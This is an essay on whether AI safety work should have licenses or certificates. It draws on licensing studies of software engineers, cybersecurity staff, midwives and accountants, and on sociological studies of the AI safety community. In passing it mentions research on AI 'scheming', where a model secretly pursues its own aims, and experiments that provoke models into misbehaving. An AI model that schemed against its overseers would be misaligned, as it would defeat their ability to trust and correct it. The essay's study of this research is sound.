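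Employers may also not have cared, and British experience suggests that this mattered a lot. In a sidebar to Speed's article, the consultant Trevor Burridge says that by 1999 British software engineers had been able to become chartered engineers for almost a decade. They didn't have to pass an American-style fundamentals exam, and long experience could sometimes replace formal training or even education. Still, only a small minority applied. Employers advertised for programming languages such as C++ and Java, not chartered status. They didn't mention it because few engineers had it, which in turn gave engineers little reason to get it.

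The fundamentals exam therefore can't be the whole explanation. The lack of a legal duty probably isn't either, since many chemical engineers also work in exempt industries and hundreds of them took their exam in 2017. Software engineers had all three reasons to stay away. The survey was misleading because saying yes to an exam takes no effort, whereas sitting one takes months of study. Anyone planning an AI safety certificate should ask employers whether it would change whom they hire or what they pay, and ask practitioners whether they would pay the fee.

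### Who may be called a software engineer

Canada's engineering regulators fought more over the name "software engineering" than over the licensing exam. In the late 1990s they sued Memorial University of Newfoundland because its computer science department, which wasn't part of the engineering faculty, had started a program with that name. The regulators said the name would mislead students into thinking they could become licensed engineers, while the university's defenders saw the lawsuit as a threat to academic freedom. The parties put the lawsuit on hold for mediation, but the dispute over the title continued for more than twenty years.

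Some regulators tried to open a route into the profession. Ontario decided in 1999 that software practitioners without an accredited engineering degree could qualify through written exams or extra experience, provided they also passed an exam on law and ethics, according to another sidebar in Speed. This route was more open than the American one, but most people in the industry still used the title without a license.

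The latest major dispute was in Alberta, where APEGA, the province's engineering regulator, asked a court to stop two technology companies, Jobber and iStock, from using "software engineer" as a job title. The court refused on November 9, 2023. Mondaq's *Software Engineer an Industry Norm or a Professional Designation* reports that the court found technology employees with that title were not practicing engineering. The government had introduced a bill that same week to lift restrictions on the title, and the change took effect on December 7. APEGA appealed because it feared the ruling would weaken protection of the word "engineer" more generally, but in 2024 the appeal court held that the new law had made the appeal moot (APEGA, 2024).

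People in Alberta's technology industry can therefore call themselves software engineers without a license, but still need one if their work counts as engineering. APEGA's *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act* blames the change on lobbying by technology companies, which said they needed the title to recruit. iNFOnews' *Engineers Canada wants Alberta to reconsider change to rules around ‘engineer’ title* reports that the national engineering body worries ministers could later lift restrictions on other titles. The government replied that the court ruling supported its view that the title didn't affect public safety.

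The government's position seems sensible for most software, because the buyer is usually a company that can find out who did the work. A title matters more when the public relies on it directly. But Alberta's exemption initially covered only the exact title "software engineer", so a company hiring an "AI safety engineer" there couldn't safely assume it applied. Other provinces set their own rules.

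### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is closer to model evaluation than most software work is, because its practitioners have to think like attackers and their opponents adapt. In the 2013 report *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?*, a US National Research Council committee warned against treating cybersecurity as a single profession, because the field contained many different jobs. A credential that suited one job could shut useful people out of another when employers were already short of staff.

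The committee wanted governments to professionalize a job only if its knowledge was well defined and fairly stable, its workers had shortcomings that a credential could fix, and the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Most alignment research would fail the first condition. Testing whether a model can break into computers would come closer to meeting it, because that work uses decades-old methods from penetration testing.

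Britain has gone further. The UK Cyber Security Council, set up in 2021 with government money, has a royal charter and keeps a register of people who meet its standard. Its titles include associate, principal and chartered, and assessors judge each applicant in a specialism such as security testing. This avoids some of the faults of the American software exam, because applicants don't have to study unrelated subjects such as thermodynamics or show expertise outside their specialism.

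The council's titles are voluntary for most jobs, as chartered engineer status was for British programmers in the 1990s, so the council still needs employers to want them. The National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, has created some demand by tying the titles to CHECK, its scheme for approving the teams that test sensitive government systems. For the leaders of those teams, the title works rather like a license for one task, while the rest of the occupation stays open to people without one.

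That is probably the most useful part of the British approach for AI safety, and the government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance already uses the council as a model. But a growing register wouldn't show that people with the titles are better testers, because people will join if a contract requires it.

### Where AI safety differs

The history of software, where people could ignore certificates, is weak evidence that an AI safety certificate would be harmless. Programmers had thousands of possible employers, so one company's demand for a certificate hardly mattered. Because AI safety has few large employers, the same demand could force most newcomers to get certified.

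Employers in the 1960s were also so short of programmers that they couldn't be choosy about diplomas, whereas junior jobs in AI safety attract so many applicants that an employer could keep a useless requirement and still fill the positions.

An AI safety exam would also be hard to keep current. A three-year revision cycle was already too slow for software in 2002, and AI changes faster. The field may also be too small for specialized exams. Software engineering has a much larger workforce but couldn't reliably attract 50 new exam candidates over two years, and far fewer people test models for biological risks.

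Knight and Leveson suggested inspecting software instead of licensing the people who wrote it, but no government could inspect every program in use. Inspection is more practical for AI safety because only a few companies train the most capable models, so a well-funded institute could test each one before release. The developers' staff wouldn't need a license for that, though the institute would still have to decide whom to hire.

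## Measured effects of entry requirements on quality, pay and access

Too few people took the software exam for researchers to tell whether licensed programmers do better work. Midwives, accountants and some other workers have faced entry rules that were much harder to avoid. Researchers have measured what happened to these workers' pay, their customers and the number of people entering their occupations.

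### Staggered adoption

A state that licenses an occupation is usually changing in other ways too. If fewer mothers die after it licenses midwives, the reason may be cleaner hospitals or better food. But American states often pass similar laws years apart, a pattern researchers call staggered adoption. This lets them compare a state that has just passed a law with states that haven't yet.

Suppose one state licenses midwives in 1915 and another in 1925. Between 1910 and 1920, maternal deaths per 10,000 births fall from 70 to 60 in the early state and from 75 to 72 in the late one. The rate falls by 10 with a law and by 3 without one, which suggests that the law prevented about 7 deaths per 10,000 births. After 1925, researchers can repeat the calculation for the late state by comparing it with states that still have no law. A new drug or an epidemic could distort one comparison, but it is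 unlikely to reach each of twenty states in the same year as that state's licensing law.

This is the difference-in-differences method from the medical school study, repeated for each change in the law. It has the same weakness, since a state may license an occupation as part of a larger health campaign. The usual calculation also compares late adopters with states that adopted long before. If a law takes years to have its full effect, those earlier states are still changing because of their own laws, which can bias the estimate. Economists fully worked out this problem only around 2020.

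### Midwives

Midwife licensing laws provide some of the best evidence that a license can save lives. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, estimate that between 1900 and 1940, requiring midwives to have a license cut maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. The requirement may also have reduced infant deaths a little, though that result is weaker.

Midwives suit this kind of study unusually well. Early in the period, most births took place at home with a doctor or a midwife in sole charge, so researchers don't have to separate one specialist's work from that of others. In most states, midwives had also faced no rules before the licensing laws. *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the study with an estimate of 6% to 7%, counts 22 states and at least a dozen municipalities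 that began to require a license in those years.

Anderson and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and each state's own trend. They used deaths from typhoid and some forms of tuberculosis to control for water and milk quality. They also checked whether the midwife laws appeared to reduce deaths from influenza, malaria, diabetes and tuberculosis of the lungs. Licensing midwives shouldn't affect any of these, so an apparent effect would have meant that the states were getting healthier for other reasons. The checks supported their view that the laws themselves had reduced maternal deaths.

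State requirements varied widely. California, Washington and Wisconsin required a diploma from a recognized school and a pass in a state exam, while Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence. Even Mississippi's rule may have helped, because puerperal fever caused 38% of the maternal deaths in the sample, and attendants could prevent many of these infections by keeping their hands clean.

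A 7% fall in all maternal deaths is a little hard to believe for the later years. Doctors attended about half of American births in 1900, and by 1935 midwives attended only 11%. If midwives' patients died at the same rate as everyone else, deaths among them would have had to fall by about 14% in 1900 and about 64% in 1935 to produce that effect. The average effect therefore probably comes mostly from the earlier laws, or from places where midwives remained common.

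The census counted deaths by state and cause, so researchers also can't link a particular death to a licensed or unlicensed midwife. Many midwives ignored the law. In a survey published in 1912, only 21 of 119 midwives in one Maryland county had a license. Some states without a license had other rules, which would make the measured benefit of licensing smaller than the true benefit. North Carolina, for example, made midwives wash their hands long before it licensed them in 1935.

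### A fifth year of college for accountants

The 150-hour rule for American accountants raised an existing standard, whereas the midwife laws introduced a new one. Only a certified public accountant (CPA), who needs a state license despite being called "certified", may audit a public company's accounts. Candidates take a national exam, and they used to need 120 semester hours of college, or about four years. Florida raised this to 150 hours in 1983, and every other American jurisdiction eventually did the same.

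Supporters said a fifth year of college would attract better candidates and improve audits, but most states didn't require the extra hours to be in accounting. In Oklahoma, a bill requiring graduate courses failed after four-year universities lobbied against it, then passed once it was reworded to let other college courses count.

Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, used exam records from individual universities for 1984 to 2004 to find out who stopped applying. The number of first-time candidates fell by about 15% under the rule, after rising by 21% in the year before it took effect, presumably because people hurried to avoid it. The number who passed all four parts in one sitting fell by 10%, and the number who failed all four fell by 14%. These two falls were not statistically different, so the rule seems to have discouraged strong and weak candidates about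 equally.

Losing the weak candidates did little for the public, because the exam would have kept them out anyway. The pass rate can rise even when fewer candidates pass. At the average university, the share of candidates who passed the whole exam rose from 16% to 17% under the rule, while the number fell from 3.75 to 2.87 per sitting.

To measure quality after the exam, Barrios collected the LinkedIn résumés of about 17,600 CPAs in 11 states. Barrios mainly compared people of the same sex who started work in the same year, some under the rule and some not. Those with the fifth year weren't promoted any faster, didn't stay longer with their employers, and were no more likely to remain in public accounting. Their descriptions of their own jobs, a rough test of the claim that the rule would improve writing, were slightly shorter and no more complex.

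Barrios acknowledges that résumés are an imperfect measure, since people choose what to put in them. The sample was designed to detect changes of 10% to 25%, so a smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed. Promotion is also partly a contest, so a firm wouldn't necessarily promote its recruits sooner if they all became slightly better. But accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster in the same data, so the measure can detect some differences.

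Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2024), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, used other measures and also found no benefit. After the rule, fewer people passed the exam on their first attempt and more had to retake it. State boards disciplined accountants at about the same rate whether or not they had entered under the rule, but this is weak evidence because only about 0.5% of CPAs are ever disciplined. Employers showed no greater preference for candidates with the fifth year in their newspaper advertisements.

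Most states have now relaxed the rule, mainly because they were short of accountants. Ohio passed the first of the new laws in January 2025, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025). The accountants' national association and the state boards then changed their model law to match. Liger-Burton's *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility* (2025) describes the new route as a bachelor's degree in accounting, two years' experience and the exam. The older routes, with more study and one year's experience, remain open.

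Both routes take about six years from the start of college, but the new one replaces a year of tuition with a year of paid work. By August 28, 2026, 44 states had adopted a new route, according to MNCPA's *When new pathways go into effect for each state*. In five of them, including California and Illinois, it takes effect between the end of December 2026 and January 1, 2027. Florida, which introduced the 150-hour rule, is not on the list.

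Because states are dropping the 150-hour rule on different dates, researchers will be able to measure the effects of removing it, as they did with its introduction. They will need to track what employers ask for as well as what the law requires. Steven Zuniga, an accounting student in Chicago, told CFO Dive that recruiters still wanted candidates with 150 hours. If large firms keep asking for a fifth year of study, abolishing the legal requirement may not bring back many of the people whom the rule discouraged.

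### Drivers and home repairs

Online platforms have given researchers a record of what customers thought of each job, which earlier studies lacked. In *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, Hall, Hicks and colleagues compared drivers who had met stricter and looser licensing rules. They found little difference in passengers' ratings or in measures of safe driving.

However, Uber runs its own background checks, so the unlicensed drivers in the comparison had also been screened. Most passengers also give five stars unless something goes badly wrong. Licensing might still prevent a few serious crashes that would not show up in ratings or hard-braking records.

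Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a platform where customers choose between bids from plumbers, painters and similar workers. Because the platform took some time to check each worker's license before displaying it, the researchers could compare the same worker's success before and after customers could see the license. Displaying the license made hardly any difference, while reviews and prices mattered a lot. States with stricter licensing had less competition and higher prices, but customers there weren't more satisfied or more likely to use the platform again.

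Customers may have assumed that everyone on the site was licensed, which would make the display uninformative. They also can't easily judge the most dangerous mistakes. A homeowner might give an electrician five stars for being punctual and tidy, and find the bad wiring years later. The study is therefore much less convincing about safety than about what customers notice.

### Does a license raise pay?

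Most economists expect licensing to raise pay. Kleiner and Krueger (2009), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, found that licensed workers earned about 18% more per hour than similar unlicensed workers. But Redbird, in *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages*, found no lasting gain.

| | Kleiner and Krueger | Redbird |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Telephone survey of 2,513 people in 2008 | More than 4.5 million workers over 30 years |
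| Comparison | People who said they needed a license and similar people who didn't | People in the same occupation in states with and without a licensing law, and before and after the law |
| Pay | About 18% higher | Between 0.19% and 1.23% lower, with no lasting change |
| Number of workers | Not estimated from the survey | Over 7% higher |
| Main weakness | Licensed people may have been more able to begin with | Many people in a licensed occupation may not need the license |

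Kleiner and Krueger controlled for factors including education, experience, industry and broad occupation. They still call their estimates "mainly descriptive", because licensed people may differ in ways the survey didn't cover. They calculated that unmeasured traits such as ability and effort could explain the whole 18% if they were about two-fifths as strongly related to licensing as the measured traits were, which seems quite possible. When they looked only at occupations that some states license and others don't, the estimate was between 9% and 17%.

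Only 17.9% of eligible people answered the survey, though the wage patterns closely matched those in a large government survey. Certification had a smaller estimated effect, about 8%, which was not statistically significant. Economists would expect a smaller effect if much of the gain came from keeping competitors out, which certification doesn't do. But a certificate may also be a weaker sign of ability, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

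Redbird avoids much of the problem of ability by comparing people within the same occupation, such as hairdressers, and by following their pay for up to twenty years after a licensing law. But Redbird had to infer who was licensed from state statutes, because the data end in 2012, before the government survey behind them began collecting information on licenses. The survey had collected that information for only seven years when NBER's *New Frontiers in Occupational Licensing Research* appeared.

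This matters most in occupations such as engineering, where every state has a licensing law but only about 28% of workers have a license. If a license raised its holders' pay by 18% and did nothing for the rest, average pay in the occupation would rise by only about 5%. *A Response to "New Closed Shop"* (Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons, 2018) presents this as its most important objection. Kleiner is not a neutral critic, since Redbird disputes his result, but the objection is sound. It explains why Redbird's estimate might be too low, though not why it would be zero, and it doesn't apply to occupations where nearly everyone needs the license.

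Deyo and colleagues also point out that 4.5 million people, divided among 50 states, 30 years and about 460 occupations, comes to only six or seven per group. Small groups make the results noisier, but pooling thousands of them can still reveal a general pattern. A more serious problem is that the survey lacks wages for the self-employed, who make up about 14% of licensed workers and include many of those with the most to gain from less competition. Deyo and colleagues also object that the employment analysis leaves out occupations that no state ever licensed. This seems less damaging, because a state that hasn't yet licensed an occupation can serve as a comparison for one that has.

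The disagreement may also reflect the mix of occupations. A florist's license that takes a few weeks to get probably has little effect on pay compared with a dentist's, which takes years. The average effect across hundreds of licenses could be close to zero even if a few strict ones had large effects.

Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that some states license more heavily than others. They found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment, whereas Redbird found that it increased the number of workers. In their model, higher wages covered about 60% of workers' costs for the required training, and customers' greater willingness to pay for licensed work offset about 80% of the higher prices. Overall, they estimated that licensing reduced the total benefit to workers and customers from the occupation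 by about 12%.

That calculation includes customers' confidence in licensed work, whether or not the work was better. It may also leave out benefits to people other than the customer, and those benefits could make a license worth its cost.

### How a formal route can open an occupation

Redbird's most useful idea, which doesn't depend on the pay result, is that employers still select applicants when an occupation has no license. They may ask their friends, or prefer applicants who remind them of themselves. An applicant with no contacts may never learn what the employer wanted. Economists, however, often compare a licensed occupation with an imaginary one that anybody can enter.

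Licensing gives an applicant a published list of steps. It also creates demand for schools that teach the required material, help with the application and introduce students to employers. The license itself is proof of competence from the state, which may persuade an employer who would otherwise have guessed the applicant's competence from race, sex or age. In Redbird's data, the share of women rose by about 2% after licensing and the share of Black workers by more than 3%. But Redbird also reports that licensing tends to widen the pay gap between men and women, because women in licensed occupations find it harder to move and often end up in the lower-paid jobs.

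This could happen even if Redbird is wrong about total numbers. Suppose an occupation has 900 white and 100 Black workers, and licensing reduces these numbers to 720 and 90. Both groups shrink, but the Black share rises from 10% to 11%. Sutherland and colleagues cite work by Blair and Chung that found licensing reduced participation more among white workers than among Black workers.

Sutherland and colleagues estimate that accounting's 150-hour rule reduced the number of new Black and Hispanic CPAs by 26% and new white and Asian CPAs by 14%. In a stricter test that compared the groups within the same state and year, entry fell 13% more for Black and Hispanic candidates.

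Money seems to explain most of this. In both groups, entry fell most in states that gave students the least financial aid. After the rule, new accountants increasingly came from universities whose students had richer parents. Asian candidates, whose families had relatively high incomes on average, showed no statistically clear decline.

Sutherland and colleagues had to guess each accountant's race from their name, which will sometimes be wrong. But they also found that the minority share of graduates fell in accounting master's programs, where students report their own race. They found one sign that the rule helped some minority accountants, though the benefit is small compared with the number who never entered. Those who entered under the rule stayed in the profession longer than earlier cohorts had, and the increase was about five months greater than for other accountants.

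These results are more compatible than they seem. A license can help outsiders when it replaces personal contacts with a clear route into the profession. Accountants already had a clear route and a national exam, so requiring a fifth year of college added a large cost without making the route clearer. AI safety organizations still hire heavily through personal networks, so a cheap, open exam might widen entry, while a compulsory master's degree could easily narrow it.

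### What predicts good work

Employers can test applicants' competence themselves instead of relying on a license. Psychologists have compared such tests in thousands of studies. They usually report the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores are useless for predicting performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined and reanalyzed earlier results in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. The last column of this table uses their correlations to show how often the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants would do the job better, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

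| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimate | Sackett and colleagues' 2022 estimate | Higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview is more like a conversation. A work sample is a task from the job, such as finding the fault in a badly designed model evaluation.

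Years of education predicted job performance much less well. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation at 0.10, which means the more educated of two applicants would do better about 53% of the time. Degrees may be more informative than this suggests, because most people in a given job have similar amounts of schooling, and counting years doesn't distinguish a degree in statistics from one in theology. But an employer who can test for knowledge of statistics will usually learn more from the test than from the degree.

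The 2022 figures are lower because Sackett and colleagues rejected some of the earlier statistical corrections. Researchers can measure job performance only for people who got the job. If an employer hires only high scorers, their scores differ little and the test looks less useful than it was, so researchers adjust the correlation between test scores and job performance upward. But many studies tested existing employees, who had often been chosen in some other way. Sackett and colleagues argued that a large correction made no sense for those studies.

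Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that existing employees can also be a narrow group, and that leaving out the correction could understate a test's value. Sackett's team defended its approach. A later review that Sackett also worked on covered newer studies and put the correlation for cognitive ability tests at only 0.22. The exact figures are disputed, but structured interviews and knowledge tests do well in both columns.

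None of these methods is very accurate alone. Even with the best of them, the lower-scoring of two candidates would be the better worker about a third of the time. Most studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which can also be inaccurate. A supervisor might rate an evaluator highly for finishing on time without knowing that the evaluator missed something.

The result for job knowledge tests is the encouraging one for a certification body, since most certificates depend on something similar. But the figure comes from employers who ranked applicants for a particular job. A pass/fail exam discards much of that information, and a general AI safety exam would cover less of what any one job requires.

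### From midwives to model evaluators

The midwife result probably applies to AI safety only where people already know what good practice is. Examiners could check whether a midwife washed her hands, and the benefit showed up as fewer deaths within weeks. Model evaluation has a few tasks like this, such as keeping dangerous biological information secure. A short compulsory course on those tasks might help even if nobody can yet say what makes an excellent evaluator.

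Accountants are a closer match for evaluators and outside auditors, since their work also requires a lot of education. The discouraging finding is that accounting lost candidates who would have passed the exam easily. A compulsory extra year might deter even more strong candidates in AI safety, because a good machine-learning engineer gives up more pay during that year than a typical accounting student does. But accountants could take their extra courses in almost any subject. A year spent testing real models under supervision might do more good, and the accounting studies don't rule that out.

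The studies of drivers and home repairs tell us less. They rely on customers to recognize good work, and developers may prefer lenient audits.

AI safety is also too small for most of these research designs. If 200 people a year became model evaluators, the number could easily vary by 14 or more by chance from one year to the next. If a new rule discouraged 15% of them, or 30 people, the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Researchers also don't have fifty governments adopting the same rule at different times to compare.

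Employers could get better evidence from their own hiring. Several institutes and companies could give applicants the same work-sample test, record their degrees without using them to decide whom to hire, and later have assessors who don't know the degrees judge the work of those hired. After a few years, the employers would have some idea whether degrees help predict the quality of people's work beyond what the test already predicts.

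## Studies of AI safety workers and their community

A few researchers have studied AI safety workers by reading what they write, mapping who works with whom and reviewing job advertisements. Most of these studies are small, and several are by people who want the field to change or who help run part of it.

### Ahmed's epistemic community

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton set out to learn who worked on AI safety. Ahmed recalled on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that they started with the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They also looked at web forums and 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization close to effective altruism. Many of the people they found had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

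Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Four practices sustain this community, according to a summary from Princeton CITP, the technology policy center where the team worked.

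Online forums and career advice bring people into the AI safety community. For years, 80,000 Hours told its readers that AI safety was important, solvable and neglected. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on advanced AI, which makes safety work seem urgent and gives journalists a number to quote. Research papers and forum posts spread ideas quickly, often without outside review. Prize competitions pay people to work on questions the community has chosen.

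These practices support each other. A student might hear about the risk from a career adviser, find the forecasts alarming, enter a competition and turn the entry into a paper that leads to a job. The work may be very good, but it never needs approval from anyone who doubts the basic premise.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge have merged. Members trust one another enough to build on forum posts within days. Their jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations give them lasting influence on the public debate. An official who hears the same view from a company, a professor and a think tank could mistake it for independent agreement.

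The team later interviewed people who work on alignment. Ahmed told Overthink that most were very earnest, and that not all of them believed in effective altruism or gave special weight to the far future. Many seemed to want a community that would take their worries seriously. This account suggests more variety than the 2024 paper does. Ahmed still used the phrase "epistemic monoculture" in the title of a talk, announced in the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025).

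Starting with the Future Fund probably made the community look more uniform than it was, because a funder committed to effective altruism will mostly support people who share its concerns or can describe their work in its terms. In Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed gives examples of the latter, computer science professors who took the money as an ordinary research grant. A team that started with security engineers might have found much looser ties.

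The paper also had sympathetic reviewers. Its editors told Hendrix that contributors to their special issue had struggled to publish elsewhere, partly because reviewers found their papers too negative about the AI community or too sweeping. The editors then had the contributors review each other's papers. The earlier reviewers may well have been defensive, but critics who review each other have the same weakness they see in AI safety's forums.

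### Replies from the community

One forum reader complained that the paper's abstract and introduction were hard to read and described a lot of activity without stating the main point. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) takes a kinder view of the community. Frazier, a law professor who directs a center on AI risk, argues that the community is too varied to dismiss as insular, because its members come from many countries and disciplines and some would lose money if governments regulated AI. But some of the variety Frazier describes comes from counting people who never called themselves members, such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

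Other insiders admit that the field is insular and explain why. According to Transformer, in 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons AI safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that the three months a fast conference takes are like three years in other fields. That is a good reason to avoid slow journals, but not to avoid showing work to skeptics, who can reply in an afternoon.

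Outsiders have noticed that the field's insularity has costs. Researchers who study language software told Transformer that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. Transformer also quotes a team that worries about research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The team thinks this research could repeat the mistakes of scientists who read too much into apes' signs 50 years ago. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon.

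*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that most academics had rarely heard terms such as "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. The safety researchers knew these terms well but were slightly less familiar with difficult machine-learning ideas. Only about ten respondents (9%) worked in AI safety, so that slight difference could easily be chance.

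### A space between fields

The sociologist Gil Eyal, whose work on autism distinguished expertise from experts, has studied AI safety with Anna Thieser. They presented the work at Stanford in March 2025, as announced in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025). A fuller version, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, was on the program of the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting.

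This work combines three studies. In the first, the researchers examine selected experiments to see how scientists make a speculative danger, such as a rogue AI, visible in a laboratory. In some experiments, scientists look for telltale behavior or build a miniature of the feared situation. In others, they put a model under stress or provide an "existence proof" by getting it to misbehave at least once. In the second study, the researchers map who writes papers with whom and find that people with both academic and commercial credentials connect universities to companies. In the third, they examine job advertisements. The Stanford version used 168 from 80,000 Hours, in which employers wanted people who combined academic rigor with industry's inventiveness, and independent thought with teamwork.

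Eyal and Thieser see these contradictions as useful rather than as problems the field will outgrow. They call AI safety a "trading zone", where people from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments can work together without first agreeing on what the work is. In their account, the ambiguity keeps all of these people involved. A vague job title, for instance, lets an employer hire either a physicist or a former hacker.

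A simpler explanation, drawn from the textbook account of professions, is that AI safety is young and hasn't settled its boundaries yet. Harding and Kirk-Giannini already call it a discipline, in the loose sense of a cohesive research community. If the field is maturing, its job descriptions should become more specific and employers should start to ask for the same qualifications, whereas the mixture should last if Eyal and Thieser are right.

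Advertisements from a single period can't settle this. Accountancy firms probably also want independent thinkers who work well in teams, so the contradictions may reflect job advertisements in general more than AI safety. The sample is also likely to miss senior people. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* notes that employers may not publicly advertise jobs for people with decades of experience.

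The field shows some signs of settling. Career advisers within the community now warn job seekers not to search only for "AI safety engineer", because companies are splitting that work into specialties closer to security or product safety. Eyal and Thieser's account seems more convincing for alignment research, where nobody has to define the job in a contract, than for evaluation and auditing, where clients need to know what they are buying.

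The ambiguity also benefits experienced candidates. Someone with a PhD and two years at an AI company can present themselves differently to each employer, while a newcomer who reads the same job advertisements may have no idea what to study.

The connections between AI safety and AI ethics also depend on a few people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) mapped more than 6,000 papers and found 83.1% homophily, meaning that about five in six links stayed within one field. Even if people chose partners at random, half the links would stay within a field if the two were equal in size, and 62.5% would if one had three-quarters of the people. But the links between the fields ran through a handful of authors, and removing those authors from the map made the separation much sharper. Exchange between the fields could therefore end if several of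 them changed jobs.

### Navaie's code and ten papers

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety claims need stronger evidence than ordinary AI research. An ordinary AI paper shows what a system can do, whereas a safety claim is that a system won't do something even when someone tries to make it. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would publish their plans, code and data, except where the information was dangerous, and would report failed experiments. Any major safety claim would need at least one independent replication by people trying to disprove it.

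The code applies to claims, so a self-taught researcher could satisfy it as well as a professor could. In that respect it is more open than a credential. But a hostile replication costs money and may require access to a developer's model, which would favor well-connected organizations.

To see how far current work falls short, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five practices.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval for all such papers |
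|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial testing | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2% to 40% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 | 0% to 28% |
| Explicit remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2% to 40% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie argues that independent verification can't be common, because even the top of the interval is only about 28%. That follows only if the ten papers are representative and were coded correctly. If one alignment paper in ten had independent verification, a random sample of ten would still contain no verified papers about 35% of the time.

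Navaie, who was proposing a code to fix the problem, also classified all ten papers alone, and another reader might have classified some of them differently. The test is strict because a paper can cite a replication of its central claim only if someone did the replication before the paper was published, so later replications don't count. The pilot had no comparison group, and Navaie acknowledges that independent replications are uncommon across AI research. The pilot therefore can't show that alignment papers are worse than other AI papers.

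Navaie calls the results indicative and is preparing a larger study of at least 30 papers with a second coder. In a separate audit of eight papers, raters using the scoring system showed good agreement after allowing for chance (kappa = 0.79), but nobody has yet checked whether papers with high scores are more reliable.

### Counting the workers

In 2017 a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, and by 2025 more than a thousand did, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. A more detailed count from September 2025 gave about 620 full-time workers at technical organizations and 489 at organizations doing policy, governance or advocacy. The person who made that count had estimated 400 in total three years earlier.

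These figures are rough. The compiler found organizations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The lists omit many Chinese groups, and the technical list includes one nonprofit twice, with 10 workers in one entry and 40 in the other. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that it had about 18 technical safety workers, not 10. A member of a Cambridge center listed with 25 policy workers thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

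The count covers people at organizations known for AI safety, so it misses, for example, a professor who spends half the week on such work but calls it something else. A broader definition of the field would add many more people. The total could easily be wrong by several hundred, but the field is still tiny compared with accountancy or software. In a field this small, one large training program can strongly influence who gets in.

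### How MATS chooses

About 2,200 people applied to that program, MATS, for its summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 (5.5%) received offers, according to a selection analysis by MATS (2026). One cohort is about a fifth the size of the technical workforce in the 2025 count.

Mentors at MATS used to review their own applicants from the start, but in 2026 the program moved the early rounds to a central process. A language model removes applicants who clearly fall short, and software scores the rest against written criteria. On the experimental research track, the 600 or so highest-scoring applicants can then apply to particular mentors, who rank their applicants.

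Research skills make up 50% of that track's score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. A degree isn't scored separately, though it may affect the scores for skills. Applicants whose experience is in a distant field have their research score multiplied by 0.6, so a score of 80 out of 100 adds 24 points to their total instead of the 40 it would add if their experience were directly relevant. This may be a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it also makes entry harder for outsiders, who could be useful to an insular field.

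MATS also collected information about applicants' beliefs. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* lists one score for engagement with AI safety and another for how applicants prioritized AI risks, neither of which is in the main formula. If reviewers relied on these scores, shared beliefs would become a condition of entry.

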